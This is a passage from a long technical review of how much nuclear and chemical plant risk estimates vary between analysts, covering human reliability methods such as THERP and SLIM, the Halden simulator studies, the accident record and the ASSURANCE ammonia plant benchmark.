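DIGMAP left out manual actions, backup systems and spurious signals. A second exercise, DIGMORE, adds a separate protection system of a different design, a hard-wired backup, the plant's ordinary control system, and units that prioritize commands. Five organizations modeled this larger system in two phases, in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 the exercise was in its final reporting phase, and in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) expected the agency's nuclear safety committee to endorse the report by the end of the year.

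VTT has already published its part in *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture* (Tyrväinen and Björkman, 2024). For a preliminary model, Tyrväinen and Björkman found some of the alpha-factor calculations so complex that they also tried a modified beta-factor model. This made the modeling much simpler and mostly gave slightly lower probabilities of shared failure, though the difference depended on the assumptions.

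A year later VTT had compared its results with those of the other participants. VTT's *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture* (2025) reports that the beta-factor model, which analysts normally regard as conservative, can be optimistic, for example when two failures are enough to disable a group. The model is also optimistic in the four-train example above. VTT also calculated a much lower reliability for the priority units when it assumed that they were all of the same design.

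## How far apart are estimates of human error?

The accident frequency of the small plant from the earlier sections is proportional to the probability that the crew fails to start the backup supply, but plant records do not provide that probability.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Human Error Classification and Data Collection* (1990), gave several reasons why data on human error are scarce. Calculating an error rate requires a count of attempts as well as errors, but plants that collect data only to prevent errors don't need to count attempts. Many of the errors that matter in a PRA happen in events so rare that only simulators can supply data, and crews may behave differently in a simulator. Staff are also reluctant to report their own mistakes or blame co-workers. The IAEA expected collecting numerical data for PRAs to remain "fruitless" for the foreseeable future.

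Analysts fill the gap with human reliability analysis, a family of methods that use the features of a task to estimate the probability of an error.

### How THERP builds an estimate

The original method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It comes from the NRC's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, prepared by Sandia National Laboratories. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to apply it.

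The analyst visits the plant, goes through the task with the staff and breaks it into steps. For each step, the analyst identifies possible errors, such as skipping an instruction or turning the wrong valve, and draws them as a tree that branches into success and error. The handbook's tables supply a nominal probability for each error. The analyst then adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or bad labeling that make errors more or less likely. Finally, the analyst adjusts for dependence, where one error makes another more likely, and for recovery, where someone notices the error in time.

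Suppose a technician tests a feedwater pump and has to close a vent valve afterward. The probabilities in this example are invented. The technician has a 0.003 probability of skipping the step and a 0.001 probability of closing the wrong valve, for a total of 0.004. The valves are badly labeled, so the analyst doubles this to 0.008. A colleague then checks the valves and would miss an open one 10% of the time. If the check is independent of the technician's work, the probability that the valve stays open is 0.008 × 0.1, or 0.0008.

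But the colleague may trust the technician and hardly look. THERP has five levels of dependence between the two errors. If the second error has probability $N$ at zero dependence, its probability after the first error is $(1+19N)/20$ at low dependence, $(1+6N)/7$ at moderate, $(1+N)/2$ at high, and 1 at complete dependence.

| Dependence | Colleague misses the open valve | Valve stays open |
|---|---|---|
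| Zero | 0.10 | 0.0008 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.0012 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.0018 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.0044 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.008 |

The choice of dependence level changes the result by up to a factor of ten. Dependence reduces the benefit of having a second person check the work, just as common cause failure reduces the benefit of a second pump. Even at low dependence, the second person misses at least 1 in 20 open valves, no matter how reliable he would be on his own.

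Two careful analysts can easily get different answers for this valve. One thinks the procedure is short and the technician ticks off each step, so she picks the table entry of 0.001 for skipping the step. She sees no problem with the labels and treats the check as independent. She gets (0.001 + 0.001) × 0.1, or 0.0002. The other thinks technicians rarely use the checklist, so he picks 0.01 for skipping the step. He doubles the total for bad labeling and assumes high dependence. He gets (0.01 + 0.001) × 2 × 0.55, or about 0.012, which is 60 times her estimate. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and their largest disagreement on any single choice is a factor of ten.

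Analysts must also judge whether the tables apply. According to Bell and Swain, most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants that its authors considered similar. Unless otherwise noted, the values are for a plant in normal operation, with staff who have spent at least six months in their positions, no protective clothing, no unusual stress, and administrative control about as good as the industry average. Bell and Swain call the comparison between these conditions and a real plant "highly subjective". The tables mostly cover actions that follow rules. There was relatively little information on errors of diagnosis or decision, which can matter a great deal in an accident.

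According to the abstract of the handbook's 1980 draft, its probabilities should be adequate for ranking different arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". A PRA is a more demanding use, because it multiplies these probabilities into an absolute accident frequency.

### Fifteen teams and a routine test

The Joint Research Centre's third exercise, the Human Factors Reliability Benchmark Exercise, tested how much such judgments matter. Fifteen teams from industry, utilities, regulators and research institutes studied the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German pressurized water reactor. One case was routine testing and maintenance, and the other was an accident in which the operators had to work out what was wrong. For the routine case, according to Poucet, the teams had to assess how likely the test was to cause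 a failure, how likely a failure was to go unnoticed, and whether an error during the test could disturb the running plant.

Boring and colleagues' 2008 review for Sandia describes the exercise in detail. Most teams used THERP or SLIM, and one or two used each of the other methods. In SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology, experts score how favorable the conditions for a task are. A formula then converts the score into a probability by comparison with tasks whose error probabilities are known. HCR, the Human Cognitive Reliability model, estimates the chance that a crew will not respond in time, based on the time available and the time a typical crew needs.

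The routine case had three phases, and each left the teams less to decide than the one before. In the first, the teams analyzed three test procedures with whatever methods and data they liked. They all had the same descriptions of the plant and its staff, the procedures themselves, and a video of the control panels and of people performing the tasks. When one team asked a question, the organizers shared the answer with the others.

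The results were virtually impossible to compare because teams had divided the procedures into different steps or concentrated on different parts of them. Their numbers were estimates of different things, so a ratio of highest to lowest would have meant little. The first phase therefore can't show how much of the numerical spread came from differences in modeling, but it shows that fifteen teams with the same documents did not all choose the same errors to analyze.

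For the second phase, the organizers removed differences in assumptions and chose two failures for every team to study. In one, the staff fail to notice that a check valve has failed. In the other, they leave vent valves open after the test, much like the technician in the example above. The organizers told all teams to use mainly THERP and SLIM. The estimates could now be compared, and they varied widely. In the final report on the exercise, Poucet attributed the spread to how teams interpreted the event, how finely they divided it, which actions they considered necessary, and how they modeled recovery and dependence.

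In the third phase, the teams only had to supply the numbers. Every team received the same precisely defined event, in which the staff fail to notice that a side port on the check valve has not closed, along with the rest of the analysis. Their estimates varied less than in the second phase, but still considerably. Teams sometimes looked up different THERP tables and frequently chose different items within the same table.

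Boring and colleagues report that in many cases the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude even without modeling differences, but they do not give a ratio for each phase. As a rough illustration, if fifteen estimates spanned three orders of magnitude, the conversion from the first section would give a standard deviation of about 0.86 decades. The six DIGMAP teams' estimates for the scram signal had a standard deviation of about 0.15 decades, but the teams had already agreed on most of their failure probabilities.

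The third phase is the most informative about the tables themselves. The teams had the same event and the same handbook, but a handbook gives teams common data only if they all choose the same line, and the description of an event may not settle which line applies. In the example above, the description would have to state whether technicians at this plant really tick off the steps.

### Why agreement between methods can mislead

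THERP and SLIM gave similar results in many cases, but the two sets of results were not fully independent, because some teams had used THERP values as the reference points for SLIM.

SLIM usually assumes a straight line between the score $S$ and the logarithm of the error probability $P$:

$$\log_{10}P=aS+b.$$

Two reference tasks fix $a$ and $b$. If a task with a score of 0.2 has an error probability of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.8 has an error probability of 0.001, then a task with a score of 0.5 gets 0.01. If the team had used a source that put both reference probabilities ten times lower, the same task would get 0.001. The experts' scores determine where a task falls between the reference tasks, but the reference values set the general level of the estimates. Teams that take those values from THERP will therefore tend to get THERP's level, even if it is wrong.

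Teams that used the same method also disagreed considerably, which Boring and colleagues found more troubling than the disagreement between methods. Teams using THERP disagreed least. Knowing which method a PRA used is therefore less informative than it seems, since another team using the same method could have produced a very different number.

### Forty minutes to act

In the second case, the plant loses its connection to the grid, and the reactor and turbine shut down. The water in the steam generators falls to a critical level within 40 minutes unless people in the control room and elsewhere in the plant take the right actions. The teams had to estimate the chance that the operators would diagnose the problem and respond correctly.

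The organizers did not restrict the models or methods in this case. Many teams included HCR in their analysis because the operators' main difficulty was understanding what was happening. The teams again divided the task in very different ways and got considerably different probabilities. The HCR calculations varied more than the THERP calculations.

A simplified calculation suggests one reason why a method based on time might vary so much. Suppose that crews' response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the natural logarithm. The probability that a crew takes longer than 40 minutes is

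$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(40/10)}{0.6}\right)\approx0.010,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If another team thinks the typical crew needs 20 minutes, it gets 0.12, which is 12 times as high. A third team might keep the median of 10 minutes but set aside 10 of the 40 minutes for opening valves once the crew has decided what to do. That leaves 30 minutes for the decision, and the probability becomes 0.034. So a factor of two in an estimate of time can become a factor of more than ten in the probability of failure.

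### More detail did not mean a better analysis

Poucet found that the most detailed analyses tended to overlook the most important human errors in a task. Some also included details that the documents did not support. Boring and colleagues suggest that so much detail may have obscured the significant actions.

Poucet nevertheless considered the processes for modeling and dividing up tasks mature. Boring and colleagues point out that this view is hard to reconcile with the results, because these processes were among the largest sources of variation. The organizers had reduced the spread by doing the modeling for the teams, but they had not found a way for teams to model tasks more consistently themselves.

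Thirty years later, Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that the choice of tasks within an event may still be a significant source of variation between analysts. A PRA might include the event "failure to start safety injection", which covers several tasks, but the standard US definition of a human failure event does not specify how many tasks to include. THERP has extensive guidance on dividing up a task, whereas some newer methods start from an event that someone else has defined.

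Real analysts get the event from the PRA but usually have to decide for themselves what it consists of, so they work under conditions somewhere between the first and second phases of the exercise. The smaller spread in the third phase therefore probably understates how far they disagree in ordinary work.

The old methods are still in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), who work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, compared THERP with a later version of HCR while developing a new PRA for the plant. They examined how the choice of method affects how much selected operator actions contribute to core damage frequency.

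### What the exercise did not measure

The comparison used single numbers without uncertainty bounds, so some of the apparent disagreements may have been within the teams' own uncertainty. For example, the two analysts of the vent valve got 0.0002 and 0.012. If each had given a range of a factor of 5 either way, the ranges would not overlap, because the lower range would end at 0.001 and the higher one would start at 0.0024. With a factor of 10, they would overlap slightly.

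Bounds copied from the handbook might not have resolved the question. Bell and Swain explain that these bounds rest on judgment and roughly cover the 5th to 95th percentile of error probabilities for a given action across all the situations in which it might occur. The bounds allow for differences between people and between plants, but an analyst who picks the wrong line of a table gets the bounds for the wrong action.

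The organizers also had no common framework for comparing the qualitative parts of the analyses. They classified how teams divided up the tasks but did not compare each team's performance shaping factors or assumptions. Teams with opposite views could therefore reach similar results without the comparison showing it, as with GRS and VTT in DIGMAP. For example, one team might expect well-trained staff and a poor procedure, while another expected the reverse.

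Boring and colleagues also point out that the final report did not fully explain why all the teams had to use THERP and SLIM in the later phases, or document how experienced the teams were with SLIM. Some of the spread may have come from people using an unfamiliar method, in which case experienced users would have agreed more closely.

The most serious gap in the exercise is that nobody compared the estimates with what operators do. It showed that the methods of the time had poor repeatability, but could not show which method or team came closest to the truth, or whether any came close. By the time Boring and colleagues wrote their review, researchers had begun to make that comparison with reactor crews in a Norwegian simulator.

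## Do the estimates match what operators and plants actually do?

Few benchmark exercises could test accuracy, because testing it requires events that happen often enough to count. Core damage is far too rare. Operators make mistakes more often, and researchers can put crews in difficult situations in a simulator and count how many fail. The best evidence on accuracy is therefore about human error probabilities, which are only one input to a PRA.

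### Tasks with known error rates

Barry Kirwan tested three methods that the British nuclear industry used widely: THERP, HEART and JHEDI. As Boring and colleagues describe, he took 30 tasks from a database of human errors. The error rates for 29 of them came from observations at plants or in simulators, and the remaining rate came from expert judgment. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the error probabilities from descriptions of the tasks.

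On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and no analyst had fewer than 60% within that range. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, centered on the true value, their standard deviation is about 0.93 orders of magnitude. About two in five estimates would then be within a factor of 3, and about one in 30 would be off by more than a factor of 100.

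A factor of ten either way is a wide margin. Someone who answered 0.01 for every task would be within it whenever the true rate was between 0.001 and 0.1. The estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts correlated significantly with the recorded rates, which is better evidence of skill because giving the same answer for every task could not produce a correlation.

The analysts were poor at judging their own accuracy. Boring and colleagues report only a 23% overlap between how accurate the analysts were and how accurate they thought they were. Overconfidence and underconfidence were equally common, so discounting everyone's confidence would not have corrected the problem.

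Most of Kirwan's tasks were ones that maintenance staff perform by skill or by following rules. He left out tasks in which operators have to work out what is wrong, so his results may not apply to diagnosing an accident.

In an experiment by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated manufacturing process under 12 combinations of motivation, task load and information load. Their overall rate of failing to shut a machine down in time for maintenance was 0.029. SLIM's estimate was 0.037, and THERP's was 0.016 or 0.024, depending on which multiplier the analyst used. All of these estimates were within a factor of two of the observed rate.

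But when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking agreed only weakly with the observed one (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). They expected task load to matter most, but motivation and information load had larger effects. A plant that relied on this ranking to reduce errors could have worked on the wrong factor, even with a good estimate of the overall error rate.

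Boring and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this experiment. The judges were not experts in the methods or in human reliability. Participants also had some incentive to keep a machine running and finish another part, so some of the "errors" may have been deliberate gambles.

### Fourteen crews in a Norwegian simulator

The NRC's commissioners had told staff to address the differences between human reliability analysis (HRA) methods and to examine whether the agency could adopt just one, according to *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009). The NRC and several partners therefore compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real crews in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway.

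NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the overall results. Fourteen licensed crews who normally ran two reactors at the same plant took part, without knowing the scenarios in advance. Thirteen teams of analysts used a wide range of methods to produce 14 sets of predictions. The staff who analyzed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions finished its review before learning how the crews had done.

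Two scenarios began with a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets water from the reactor leak into the steam system. The crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator, then cool and depressurize the reactor. In the complex version, a steam line also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak failed.

In the other two scenarios, the steam generators lost all their feedwater. Before the generators boiled dry, the crew had to start "bleed and feed", which means pumping emergency water through the reactor and releasing it through relief valves. The procedure told crews to start when the level in two generators fell below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck above 12%, so the gauges never showed two generators below that level.

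| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| **Burst tube** | |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within 5 minutes (indicator wrongly shows it closed) | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged generator (complex) | 7 of 14 |
| Depressurize the reactor (complex) | 2 of 14 |
| Depressurize the reactor (basic) | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged generator (basic) | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor (basic) | 1 of 14 |
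| Cool the reactor (complex) | 0 of 14 |
| Shut off the leaking relief valve within 5 minutes (indicator shows it open) | 0 of 7 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | 0 of 14 |
| **Loss of feedwater** | |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry (complex) | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within the next 25 minutes, after failing to do so in time (complex) | 0 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry (basic) | 0 of 10 |

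The comparison between predicted and observed failure rates is based on 26 failures in 139 attempts, and 21 of those failures came from three tasks. Simulator problems left only ten usable crews for the feedwater scenarios.

### Where the predictions missed

The analyst teams' predictions spanned about a factor of 100 for the burst-tube tasks and a factor of ten or slightly more for the feedwater tasks, even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task. Taken together, the predictions ranked the four hardest burst-tube tasks correctly, although many individual teams got the order wrong.

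Many of the estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. A team from Mexico's national university used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and put the chance of failing to shut off the relief valve with the misleading indicator at 0.025. All seven crews failed, which would have had a chance of about six in a trillion if 0.025 had been right and the crews were independent. A team from the NRC, using ASEP and THERP, put the chance of failing to isolate the damaged generator in the complex scenario at 0.02. Seven of the 14 crews failed, and the chance of at least that many failures at that rate is less than one in two million.

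In the simulator, crews following the right procedure still had to interpret what was happening as they worked through the steps, but both teams had assumed they would have nothing left to diagnose. These errors also cast doubt on regulators' common practice of treating methods like ASEP as a safe upper bound. The NRC found that none of the methods was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic, although ASEP's developer had justified its simplicity by claiming that it generally gives cautious estimates.

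Some estimates were too high. Seven crews let the steam generators boil dry in the complex feedwater scenario, but all seven then started bleed and feed within 25 minutes. Most teams had expected the first failure to make a second much more likely, as THERP's dependence formulas imply. But by then the stuck gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to see, and a pump that had distracted some crews had stopped.

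The evidence against these high estimates is weaker. The Mexican team put the chance of failing this second task at 0.312. If that had been right, there would still have been about a 7% chance that all seven crews succeeded.

Small samples are even less useful for checking low estimates. With no failures in 14 attempts, the study's 90% interval for the error probability runs from 0.0001 to 0.13. Two teams' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000 and both fit the observations. To show at 95% confidence that an error probability is below 0.001, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The simulator data could therefore show that estimates for very hard tasks were too low, but could not confirm the small probabilities that PRAs use for easier ones.

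The assessors responded by giving more weight to whether analysts had predicted the crews' actual difficulties. Analysts using methods that described in detail how a crew might go wrong often did predict them, but their numbers were not reliably better. No method was best across all the tasks.

### What counts as a failure

The failure counts also depend on how strictly the organizers defined success. Every crew isolated the damaged generator in the basic scenario, but one crew exceeded the time limit. The NRC's summary lists no failures on this task, while its detailed results list one.

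Some successes were also doubtful. Only three crews in the complex scenario started bleed and feed in time. Two started because their own actions had raised the reactor pressure, which was a separate reason to start, and neither had recognized that the gauges were wrong. The third had noticed the faulty readings but waited too long to act, and succeeded only because it had been slow at an earlier step, which made the generators take longer to boil dry.

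*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) explains that the success criteria were often stricter than a normal PRA would use, and that crews who missed a deadline often completed the task later. The observed rates are therefore not suitable for a plant's PRA. The strict criteria do not account for the optimistic predictions, because the analysts had the same criteria and were estimating the chance of missing those deadlines.

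### The same method in different hands

At Halden, only one team used each method, with one exception, so an inaccurate estimate could have come from the method or the analysts. In a follow-up study at a US plant's training simulator, at least two teams used each method. The study had nine teams, using four methods or close variants, and four crews of five operators. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes the results.

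Unlike the Halden teams, the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Some of the Halden teams had complained that their lack of access limited their analysis.

The crews failed in seven of 15 attempts. All four failed the hardest task, which began with a loss of cooling to the seals of the reactor's main pumps. They had to stop the pumps and start another one before the seals overheated, while a separate electrical fault set off many alarms. Three of four failed to deal properly with a burst steam generator tube that followed a complete loss of feedwater. All four succeeded in starting bleed and feed, and all three crews that faced an ordinary burst tube handled it successfully.

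Even four failures out of four rule out only failure probabilities below about 0.47 at 95% confidence. That was enough to show that many teams had been too optimistic about the hardest task. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, except for the order of the two hardest.

For most tasks in the US study, teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other. One large discrepancy arose because a team had misunderstood the definition of the task. These ratios aren't directly comparable with the factor of 100 for the burst-tube tasks at Halden, because two teams tend to cover a narrower range than 14. Two estimates a factor of ten apart suggest a standard deviation of about 0.9 decades, while a factor of 100 after removing the highest and lowest of Halden's 14 estimates suggests about 0.8. Many pairs of teams in the US study were closer than a factor of ten, so their agreement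 may have been better than Halden's, but we can't conclude from the ratios alone that using the same method removes most of the spread.

Liao and colleagues found that a major source of the differences was how analysts chose to apply a method. For example, analysts had to decide which steps of a procedure to include when estimating how long a task takes, and whether to account for a crew noticing its own mistake. When a method had no category for a difficulty they found, some analysts stretched another category to cover it. Some teams also relied more heavily than others on what trainers told them, which sometimes made the estimates worse.

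All the teams agreed that the ordinary burst tube was the easiest task, but their estimates for it varied greatly. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts have no shared view of how often crews fail in good conditions. The simulator results could not show which estimates were right, because three successes are compatible with almost any low probability of failure.

The NRC's full report found that teams using the same method sometimes gave similar totals but disagreed about how much of the risk came from errors in diagnosing the problem and how much from errors in carrying out the response. A plant would need better information for its operators to reduce diagnosis errors, and simpler actions to reduce errors in the response.

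The predictions in the US study were generally closer together and more accurate than those at Halden. Analysts may have learned from the Halden study, since some had taken part in it and most knew its results. US teams may also have found US crews easier to predict, and the plant visits may have helped. Liao and colleagues could not separate these explanations because all three conditions changed at once.

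### Core damage accidents

The accident record is the only direct test of an estimated core damage frequency. Simulator studies cannot measure that frequency directly, because researchers would have to simulate many thousands of years of plant operation with realistic equipment failures, crews and outside hazards.

WASH-1400 estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly that long, so one core melt would be expected if the estimate applied to all of them. There have been three widely known accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Whether this contradicts the estimate depends on what one counts:

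| Count | Events | Reactor-years (approx.) | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 22% |

The 0.4% overstates the evidence against the estimate, because the calculation counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent although one tsunami caused them all. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so five is the right count for the average. But only three accidents were independent, so 8% is the better guide to whether chance could explain the record.

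Critics argue that nuclear risk estimates are too low because accidents have happened more often than the estimates imply. Some also count partial fuel melting at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan and Saint-Laurent in France, which raises the observed rate further. They say the models leave out the kinds of causes that led to real accidents, including poor management and natural hazards worse than the designers had assumed.

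Defenders reply that a worldwide average is weak evidence about the risk at a particular plant. Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different from the reactors in WASH-1400, and operators and regulators made changes after each accident. A PRA of a modern plant describes the plant after those changes, while the historical record includes decades of operation before them.

This is a fair objection to using the average as a forecast, but it can be taken too far. If analysts exclude each accident after it happens because it involved an unusual design or an exceptional wave, the remaining record will always look reassuring. An analyst who leaves out Chernobyl should also leave out the operating years of similar reactors. A tsunami can't contradict an estimate that covers only failures inside the plant, but such an estimate leaves out part of the plant's total risk.

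The accident record is inconsistent with some claims. If the average frequency over the history of nuclear power had been one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 0.1%. But the record is too short to establish whether today's best plants have reached that level. The roughly 430 reactors in operation would have to run for about 700 years without an accident to demonstrate it at 95% confidence.

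The US record is even less informative. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years gives a 95% interval from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. Two teams' estimates for the average US plant could therefore differ by a factor of 200 and both be consistent with this record.

### Near misses

Analysts can get more data from precursors, events in which part of an accident sequence occurs but the core survives. Regulators also use them to monitor plants. For each precursor, the analyst takes the failures that occurred as given, assigns everything else its normal failure probability, and calculates how likely core damage was.

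The small plant from the earlier sections loses the grid 0.05 times a year and has two generators that each fail to start 2% of the time. Its model predicts a grid loss with exactly one failed generator about twice in 1,000 reactor-years. If a group of such plants had ten of these events in that time, the model would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of ten or more is less than one in 20,000. The same plants would probably have had no core damage, so counting these precursors can reveal an error long before accidents do.

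Turning precursors into a core damage frequency is harder. With one generator out, cooling fails if the valve, the other generator or its pump fails, which has a probability of about 0.022. The crew then fails one time in ten, so each event has a 0.0022 chance of core damage. With two expected events per 1,000 reactor-years, this gives a frequency of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, about one and a half times the model's own total of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. This estimate is too high even if the model is exactly right, because it counts the failure of both generators twice, once starting from each generator.

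Precursors can also make a plant look safer than it is. In these events the second generator started, so the crew never had to use the backup supply, and the one-in-ten chance that they fail still comes from the model. If the crew would in fact fail every time, the plant's core damage frequency would be ten times as high, but the number of precursors would be the same.

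## How much did teams differ on chemical plants and airborne releases?

The reactor exercises described so far stopped at the failure of a system, an operator error or core damage. Analysts of chemical plants also have to estimate how much gas escapes, where the wind takes it, and what it does to anyone who breathes it, because the users of their work want to know how likely the plant is to kill people who live nearby. Planners use the answer to decide where to allow houses.

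### From a broken pipe to a map of risk

Analysts list accidents that could release a dangerous substance, such as a pipe rupture, and estimate how often each will happen. Some build fault trees for this, while others take the frequency directly from general statistics, such as ruptures per metre of pipe per year. The analysts then calculate how fast the substance escapes, how much of it evaporates, and how the cloud spreads in different weather. They use a dose-response curve to convert the concentration and exposure time into a probability of death.

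The main result is individual risk. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, define it as the probability that a person who stays unprotected in one place around the clock for a year will die from an accident at the plant. For a location $x$, it is roughly

$$R(x)=\sum_i f_i\sum_w p_w\,D\big(C_{iw}(x),\,t_i\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the frequency of accident $i$, $p_w$ is the fraction of the time with wind and weather $w$, $C_{iw}(x)$ is the resulting concentration at $x$, $t_i$ is the exposure time, and $D$ is the dose-response curve. For example, suppose a tank ruptures once in 100,000 years, the wind blows toward a certain house a tenth of the time, and someone there would then die with a probability of 0.2. The tank adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the risk at that house. Analysts add up all the accidents, then draw a line on the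 map through the points where the risk is the same, for instance 10⁻⁵ per year.

The dose-response curve is steep, so a modest disagreement about concentration can greatly change the estimated probability of death. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the French planning system assumes breathing 6,200 parts per million (ppm) of ammonia for 30 minutes kills 1% of people. Suppose the probability of death is $D=\Phi(a+\ln(C^2t))$, with $\Phi$ as before and $a$ set so that $D$ equals 1% at that dose. Doubling the concentration then raises the probability to about 17%, and halving it lowers the probability to about 0.01%.

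### Eleven teams and an ammonia store

The Joint Research Centre ran its first chemical exercise between 1988 and 1990, and Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in 1992. Eleven teams analyzed an ammonia storage plant. As Boring and colleagues describe, each team first carried out a full risk analysis, from identifying hazards to estimating the risk. The organizers compared the results, then gave the teams partial exercises to find out where the differences came from.

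Most teams asked what could go wrong at each point in the process, then chose the releases that mattered. The other four listed every plausible break in a pipe or component and took frequencies from historical data and engineering judgment. The two approaches produced quite different results, and teams that used the same approach also disagreed. Boring and colleagues give no ratios, but they trace many of the differences to input data. For example, frequencies from fault trees differed considerably from those in historical data banks.

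One part of the exercise was designed to separate the effect of the team from the effect of the method. According to CORDIS, one team planned to analyze the plant twice with the SAFETI software package, first quickly with the default settings and then in detail, to show how much the method mattered. The Dutch housing ministry would independently repeat the quick analysis so that the two teams' results could be compared. Each comparison would rest on a single pair of results.

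### Seven teams and eleven agreed accidents

A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. The centre and Risø National Laboratory in Denmark coordinated it. Seven teams from six countries analyzed another ammonia plant, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurized tanks for up to 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a truck station. The owners wanted to remain anonymous, so the organizers changed the description of the surroundings and the weather.

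No two teams used the same method to identify hazards, but they all found the most severe accidents. Each team listed some accidents that others did not, and terms such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event" meant different things to different teams. The teams therefore agreed on eleven reference accidents for all of them to analyze.

Six teams estimated the frequencies of these accidents. For the rupture of a pressurized tank, the lowest estimate was once in 2 million years and the highest was once in 77,000 years, a factor of 26. The estimates for most of the other accidents differed by more.

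Some of the differences between teams had little to do with risk analysis itself. For example, one team assumed that a certain pipe was 100 metres long and in use for 20 hours a year, with a rupture rate of 10⁻⁷ per metre per year. Another assumed 900 metres, constant use and twice the rupture rate. Their estimates of the pipe's rupture frequency were 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a factor of 8,500 apart. The hours of use account for a factor of about 440, the length for a factor of nine, and the rupture rate for only a factor of two.

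The teams had visited the plant only once, and all later communication with its staff went through the coordinators. The spread in the first estimates therefore probably overstates how much analysts would disagree in ordinary work. To correct for this, the organizers set common values for the length and hours of use of the pipes, the number of deliveries and the number of tanks in use. The teams then recalculated their frequencies:

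| Accident | Highest divided by lowest, first estimates | Highest divided by lowest, common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe from the ship terminal ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe to the users ruptures | 12 | 19 |
| Supply pipeline ruptures | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurized tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurized tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
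| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |

The median ratio fell from 150 in the first column to 44 in the second. For six teams, these ratios suggest standard deviations of about 0.86 and 0.65 base-10 logarithmic units.

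Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining spread was basically one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. This is generous, since three other accidents still had ratios above 100. The spread increased for three of the eleven accidents. For the truck's tank, it increased because one team's estimate rose by a factor of more than 600, which Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain. The change moved this accident from last to fourth in that team's ranking.

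In their first estimates, the teams agreed more on ranking than on absolute frequency. Four of the six teams considered a failure of the ship's unloading arm the most likely accident, and Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that a rupture of the truck's tank was the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required instead of calculating frequencies, and by that measure the ship's unloading arm was one of the least likely to fail. Counting failures ignores how likely each one is, so an accident that requires four common failures ranks as less likely than one that requires a single very rare failure.

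### Why the organizers could not separate the causes

Lauridsen and colleagues wanted to divide the disagreement into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. They managed to quantify only parameter uncertainty, and described the other two in words.

The organizers could have measured model uncertainty only by giving every team the same inputs and comparing the results, but the teams' models needed different inputs. A team that takes the frequency of a pipe rupture from a general table needs one number, while a team with a fault tree needs a number for each cause of rupture. Even two fault trees may share only some causes, and their results could differ because they combine causes differently or leave out different ones.

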